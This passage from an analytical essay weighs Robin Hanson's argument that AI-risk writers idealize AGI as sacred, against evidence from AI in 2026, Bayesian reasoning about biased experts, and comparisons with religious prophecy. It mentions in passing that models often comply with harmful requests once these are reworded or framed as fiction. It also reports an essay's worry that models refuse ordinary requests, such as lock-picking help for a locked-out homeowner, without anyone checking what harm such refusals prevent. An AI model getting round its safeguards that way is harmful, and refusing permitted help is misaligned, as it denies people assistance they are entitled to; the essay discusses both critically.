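A better objection came from a reader who compared AI safety with nuclear physics. Most nuclear reactions are harmless, but people were wise to worry about the few that could destroy civilization. Safety researchers likewise concentrate on one dangerous type of AGI without claiming that no other type can exist, which explains why they seldom distinguish between types in discussions. This defence does not fully apply to Yudkowsky, who thinks that AGI will almost certainly be lethal on the current path, and the reader allowed that Hanson could criticize him for that. The reader also thought that AGI sceptics idealize AGI too, by making their definition ever more godlike so that no real system can meet it.

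Someone else called the post a "weakman", meaning an attack on a weak version of the opposing view. That is only partly fair, since Yudkowsky is one of the most influential writers on AI risk and Hanson was entitled to answer him. But Christiano's essay had been public for three years and Critch's for more than one, and neither fits Hanson's description. Hanson said he was listing common assumptions, which allows for such exceptions.

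### Both pictures and AI in December 2026

Hanson's default scenario describes the competition accurately. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have models of broadly similar strength, and Chinese developers are some months behind. New models overtake the leading ones within months. Developers also keep training replacements rather than patching one system indefinitely, much as Hanson would expect from the history of software.

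The scenario is less accurate about specialization, because a few general-purpose models now do a very wide range of work. The same model can write software, translate, summarize legal documents and solve mathematics problems. Specialized systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, are still used alongside them. Today's AI falls short of the AGI that does everything at least as well as a human, but it is even further from a world of narrow tools.

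The rate of improvement may not have been steady either. METR, an independent AI evaluator, measures tasks by how long they take skilled humans, then estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR reported that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019 on its largely software-based tasks, with signs of a faster pace from 2024.

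Developers also use their models to write code and help with research, and AI that speeds up AI research is the feedback that foom depends on. This is not yet foom, because several companies are improving their models at once and outsiders can measure the progress as it happens. Hanson could also point to the share of human jobs that AI has replaced, which is how he judged progress in the podcast debate, where he thought AGI might be a century away. That share can rise slowly even while AI's abilities grow quickly, because organizations take time to change. But his default scenario is explicitly about abilities, and the steady rate it assumes for them looks doubtful.

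Evidence on values supports Hanson's doubt that an AI would have a separate module for them. If a model stored its values in one place, changing them there should change its behaviour everywhere, but training a model to behave well in some situations often fails to carry over to others. For example, models that refuse a harmful request in plain words have often complied when users reworded it or disguised it as fiction. This inconsistency is also evidence against perfect coherence in present systems. It fits equally well with Yudkowsky's earlier claim that developers could not reliably put chosen values into an AI.

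It has become harder to draw a sharp line between AGI and other AI. In *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, a talk at Google DeepMind, the economist Tyler Cowen (2026) accepted that very powerful AI is coming but called it "a continuum rather than a discrete point". Current systems also don't cooperate perfectly. Organizations are rapidly deploying AI agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), a report by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, treats failures in the interaction between agents as a separate risk.

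Several features remain untested because they concern systems far beyond present ones. Nobody knows whether a much more capable AI would become fully coherent, keep its goals forever, improve itself without limit or persuade people of almost anything. Cooperation through reading code is also untested, since Yudkowsky's argument explicitly excludes agents of only human-level intelligence. Today's competition between developers doesn't settle whether one system will eventually dominate, because someone who expects foom also expects rival companies to have similar models until shortly before it happens.

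## Would sacredness explain these beliefs, and would it count against them?

Some influential writers, though not all, expect AGI to have several of Hanson's thirteen features. Hanson attributes this expectation to the appeal of a more sacred AI. If he is right, these writers should also treat AGI as sacred in ways unrelated to idealizing it. Their beliefs could still be true, because people sometimes believe true things for bad reasons.

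### How well AGI fits the correlates

*AGI Is Sacred* compares AGI only loosely with the correlates of sacredness. The table compares each of Hanson's seven themes with how AI-risk writers treat AGI.

| Theme | What fits | What does not |
|---|---|---|
| Value | Many consider its arrival the most important event ahead | Few want it for itself, and some want to prevent it |
| Showing value | Some devote their careers to it | They express little joy or serenity about it |
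| Binding groups | A community has formed around the concern | Members openly disagree about what AGI would be like |
| Setting apart | Many draw a sharp line between AGI and other AI | They rank it against other risks when deciding what to fund |
| Idealizing | Some accounts give it unity, coherence and permanence | Others describe many opaque, competing systems |
| Feeling over calculating | AGI resists precise definition | They estimate probabilities and argue at length |
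| Contact | Little | AGI has no obvious relics or holy days |

Supreme importance and idealization, the two features Hanson stresses, fit best. *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, an essay from Perry World House, a University of Pennsylvania institute, gives a good example of idealization. It criticizes a book chapter on security that considers a race to reach "a single, perfect, unquestionable dominant intelligence". The chapter is about international politics, so this way of talking is not confined to AI safety researchers.

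Reverence for experts only partly fits Hanson's account of the sacred. Well-known safety researchers have a lot of prestige among people who worry about AI. But many of these people distrust the experts who build AI and want governments to oversee them, whereas Hanson expects people to let the experts in a sacred area govern themselves.

The idea that people feel the sacred rather than calculate about it fits AI-risk thinking worst. In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord gives AI a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe within a century and climate change 0.1%. *The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims*, an essay by a student of philosophy and religion, criticizes those figures for making climate change look minor. Accurate or not, the figures put AI on the same scale as other dangers, and people usually dislike such comparisons when they hold something sacred. Hanson could reply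 that Ord's figures are personal judgements, and that attaching a number to a conviction does not mean a calculation produced it. That's true, but publishing a number also invites other people to dispute it.

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to break down what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI risk between 2018 and 2026. It compared 9,182 pairs of arguments about existential risk, each with one from an optimist and one from a pessimist, and looked for root disagreements, those that did not depend on any other. About 40% of these concerned causes, 26% forecasts and 11% values. Value judgements made up nearly 17% of the premises, so they divided the two sides less often than their share of the discussion would suggest. In one pair, the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both treated extinction as unacceptable but disagreed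 about whether AI would improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up.

If pessimists mostly held AGI sacred, one might expect more conflict over values than Koçak and colleagues found. But their study covers only the reasons people give, not why they give them. Someone can defend a sacred belief with causal arguments, as Aquinas did.

Hanson also lists the belief that "We didn't make S; S made us", where S is the sacred thing. This does not fit a machine that people are trying to build. It is closer to the pessimists' view that dangerous abilities will emerge in AI without anyone designing them, though the pessimists still blame the builders. It best fits the views of some "accelerationists", who want AI to advance as fast as possible and describe superintelligence as assembling itself out of technology and markets.

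### Can people hold a feared thing sacred?

Hanson has given two answers on whether something people view negatively can be sacred. *Beware Sacred Cows* associates the sacred with awe and joy, "not disgust or revulsion", but also includes fear among the emotions it evokes. In the comments, Hanson agreed that war is sacred in many ways. In his later list, which *Sacred values of future AIs* reproduces, sacred things are "highly (or lowly) valued", and people fear them and submit to them. So fear of AGI does not count against his theory. It is harder to reconcile submission with AI-risk writers' desire to control AGI or stop people from building it.

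The all-good God in Hanson's example is a poor model for a machine that might kill everyone, but some medieval Muslim and Christian scholars had an idea of God that fits better. According to Moynihan's *Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates*, they objected that a rationally ordered universe would limit God's freedom. They came to imagine God as sheer power, able to manipulate matter and minds without limit, and distinguished how God had chosen to act from everything God could do. Moynihan compares this to the distinction between an "aligned" superintelligence, which acts in line with human interests, and an unaligned one. This idea of God explains the extreme persuasive powers in Hanson's list better than a loving God does. It also shows that people can revere a frightening being, but not that AI-risk writers do.

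Perhaps the cause of slowing AI is sacred, rather than AGI itself. The co-founder of an AI startup complained that slowing AI had become a "sacred" value among effective altruists, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. As evidence, he told a group of them that a prominent member had publicly called him a "sellout and traitor" for starting the company. Others replied that the accuser did not speak for the movement. Some said the anger was about trust, because the co-founder had previously worked at a research organization with funders who cared about AI safety. The incident fits Hanson's claim that people take offence when someone seems to reject what their group holds sacred, but people also resent perceived disloyalty over ordinary things.

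This version would explain some of the correlates, such as group loyalty and sacrifice, but it would weaken the argument about the thirteen features. If people revere the effort to prevent a catastrophe, they should idealize that effort, and Hanson would need another reason for them to imagine AGI as perfectly coherent or free of rot.

Hanson later suggested a different psychological explanation, that people fear future AIs more than they fear future humans because they treat AIs as an alien "other". This explains hostility without appealing to reverence, but not why anyone would imagine the AIs as unified or permanent.

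### Simplification as a rival explanation

Theorists in many fields idealize the things they study because real ones are too complicated to reason about. Economists assume perfectly consistent consumers, but few people would say that economists consider consumers sacred. AI-risk writers may imagine a perfectly coherent AGI for the same reason. Critch and Krueger suggested that this is also why researchers often study the case of one human instructing one AI.

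*Set Sail For Fail?*, an essay about whether AGI could defeat humanity, openly makes such a simplification. It assumes "for simplicity" that the AI's goal is to make Earth uninhabitable. This lets the essay examine the AI's power separately from the question of how to give an AI good goals, which explains the simplification without any appeal to sacredness.

Simplification explains some of the thirteen features better than others. A single agent with fixed goals is easier to analyse than an economy of agents whose goals change, and unlimited persuasion can serve as a worst-case assumption. But simplification does not explain why someone would revere experts on AGI or consider work on it especially praiseworthy. It also fails as an explanation when a writer begins to treat a simplifying assumption as a forecast.

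These beliefs may also reflect which stories are easiest to tell. One effective altruist suggested that people underrate the possibility of gradual, decentralized AI risk because stories about it are harder to tell and less familiar than stories about one powerful being. If so, popular accounts should idealize AGI more than technical ones. Hanson's theory instead predicts that the most devoted people idealize it most, including those who know the technical work well.

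A survey could help separate these explanations. Hanson has already polled people on how sacred they find sixteen areas of life. He could ask AI researchers the same question about AGI, and also ask which of the thirteen features they expect it to have. If he is right, those who revere AGI more should expect more of the features, even among people with similar technical knowledge. If simplification is the main cause, researchers should idealize firms and governments about as much when modelling them, and should drop the assumptions once someone offers a workable alternative. The existing evidence on this last point somewhat favours simplification, since Christiano and Critch both published alternatives to scenarios with a single dominant AGI, and other safety researchers developed them instead of treating them as heresy.

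Hanson's argument also requires that enthusiasts generally make their subjects more sacred, but at least one of the further examples he gave in the comments, the skies, looks doubtful. Aristotle thought the heavens were made of a special, unchanging substance, while modern astronomers think stars are made of ordinary matter and eventually burn out. That change made the skies less sacred, though Hanson may have had another period in mind.

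### From a biased belief to a false one

Even if Hanson's explanation is right, concluding from it alone that the beliefs are false would be a genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging a claim by where it came from instead of by the reasons for it. Someone might believe a bridge is unsafe because they dislike the engineer, and it could still be unsafe. A LessWrong commenter who sometimes calls the AI-risk movement a "robot cult" likewise treated whether the danger is real as a separate question from what the group is like.

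The origin of a belief does matter when somebody relies on the believers' judgement. Take an illustrative case, with invented numbers. A woman who knows little about AI thinks there is a 20% chance that a single AI system will come to dominate all others. She then learns that a well-informed community believes it will. How far she should change her mind depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability that the community would believe the claim if it were true, divided by the probability that it would believe it if it were false:

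odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

A 20% chance means odds of 1 to 4. If the community would hold the belief with 90% probability if it were true and 20% if it were false, the ratio is 4.5. Her odds rise to 4.5 to 4, or about 53%. Suppose she then learns that the community finds a single dominant AI appealing for other reasons, and would hold the belief with 60% probability even if it were false. The ratio falls to 1.5, and her estimate should be only about 27%.

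So evidence of bias can make a large difference to someone who relies on experts. But it only moves her back towards her starting point of 20%, not below it, unless the community is more likely to hold the belief when it is false than when it is true. It also doesn't weaken the arguments themselves. If she reads Yudkowsky's comparison of AI with human evolution, she can judge for herself how much a single example proves, whatever attracted him to it.

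Bias can still affect which arguments a person hears. Hanson lists reluctance to listen to criticism among the correlates of treating something as sacred, and a community with that reluctance may produce many arguments for its view and few against it. She should therefore look for objections outside the community before concluding that there are no good ones.

Hanson also offers his default scenario as a reason to doubt the thirteen features, so he does not commit the fallacy in its simplest form. Few critics have responded to his argument about sacredness. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, for example, responds to his forecasts. Most of the direct discussion of the sacredness argument is in the comments under his post.

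### Comparisons with failed prophecies

Other critics use religion more directly as evidence against AI risk. One critic within effective altruism compares the case for AI risk to a man's claim that a god is coming, perhaps in 20 years and perhaps in 200, and that people will have heaven on earth if they prepare and die if they don't. All past claims of this form have been false, so the critic gives such arguments almost no weight.

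It is hard to decide what counts as the same form. In the replies, one person compared AI to atomic weapons as a physicist might have described them in 1942, and to the arrival of Europeans in the Americas, where small groups with better technology destroyed large societies. The critic answered that these cases lack the promise of heaven. But many AI-risk arguments depend only on the danger, and the record of failed messiahs is weak evidence about new weapons or invasions. Believers also think they know what their messiah wants, whereas much of the worry about AI is that nobody can be sure what it would want.

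*The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims* tries to avoid this difficulty by comparing track records. It cites a review of 17 climate models published between 1970 and 2000. All of them correctly predicted warming, and ten also got the amount about right. AI researchers, by contrast, had repeatedly promised too much. For example, Japan's Fifth Generation project began in 1981 and ended in disappointment in 1992, after the government had spent $850 million. The essay concludes that climate change deserves priority, but it accepts that AI is a real risk and expresses uncertainty about how much the religious parallel should lower anyone's confidence.

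A group's track record is better evidence than its resemblance to a religion because it directly tests whether the group's predictions come true. But these failed predictions are decades old, and in the 2020s AI has more often exceeded forecasts than fallen short of them. The failed predictions were also about how soon AI would become capable, not whether capable AI would be dangerous.

Historians have argued about similar inferences. In 1949 the philosopher Karl Löwith claimed that the modern idea of progress was a disguised version of the Christian belief in a final salvation, and therefore illegitimate. Hans Blumenberg replied in 1964 that the idea of progress had developed partly because the apocalypse repeatedly failed to come. He thought people then stretched a reasonable idea too far by using it to answer questions that religion had left open, such as the purpose of history.

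Moynihan takes a similar view of AI. He finds religious echoes in both hopes and fears about it but considers the risks very real. He distinguishes extinction from an apocalypse, which completes a moral order. After human extinction, the universe would continue with no one to care about it. Religious influence troubles him most when people expect an aligned AGI to bring history to a perfect end, with final answers that humanity could lock in permanently. On his account, readers should be at least as suspicious of promises about AI as of warnings.

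### The same test for people who dismiss the risk

If a shared view of AGI can bind the people who fear it, shared confidence in progress can do the same for people who dismiss their fears. Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, describes a dream in which technology repairs the world and frees the mind from the body, and traces it to the futurists Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil. Farrell, in *The Singularity is Nigh!*, likens the dispute between accelerationists and "doomers" to a religious schism. He recalls that the French utopian Henri de Saint-Simon proposed a religion of progress two centuries ago, with Isaac Newton as its chief saint.

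The woman in the example should discount the opinions of both groups. Suppose a community of sceptics rejects the idea of a single dominant AI. If its judgement were as reliable as the first community's seemed to be, learning of this rejection alone would lower her estimate from 20% to about 5%. If the sceptics would often reject the idea even if it were true, because they want AI to advance freely, her estimate should fall only to about 14%. If the two groups are equally biased and independent of each other, their opinions cancel out, and she has to look at the arguments.

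Hanson's theory should be judged the same way. He became interested in the sacred because other people's reverence kept getting in the way of his proposed reforms, so he had a motive to see it as a bias. That motive is a reason to check his examples carefully, but it does not make the theory wrong.

### Sacred values inside AI systems

The main later application of the theory to AI is about what AI systems themselves might hold sacred. *Sacred values of future AIs* imagines many systems that need shared values in order to coordinate. Developers already train models to be helpful, harmless and honest, so those values are the obvious candidates. The essay predicts that the systems might then serve these values badly, much as Hanson thinks Americans serve health badly by revering medicine. For example, a model might refuse to explain lock-picking to someone locked out of their own house, and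 nobody would check whether such refusals prevent any harm. It might also deny that honesty and harmlessness can conflict.

The essay's author calls the idea very speculative. To test it, the author asked Claude, an AI model, to score these values against 62 of Hanson's correlates, and lists 19 good fits and ten poor ones. Several of the good fits describe people rather than AI systems, such as the public reaction to OpenAI's move away from nonprofit status. The list also seems rather easy to satisfy, since so many correlates can appear to fit a training goal for chatbots, and this makes AGI's partial fit less impressive. However, the proposed remedies, which are to measure whether refusals reduce harm and to train models to admit conflicts between their values, would be sensible even if no AI held anything sacred.

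The commenter who credited devotion with most good art and research also argued that societies need sacred values to protect public goods. If people treated democracy as one consideration among many, the commenter argued, governments and armies would find strong reasons to take control. Humanity's survival might likewise depend on AI systems having something like a sacred devotion to it. One person objected to Hanson's preference for a practical approach by citing the government deficit, which governments have failed to fix even though people want to reduce it and nobody treats it as sacred.
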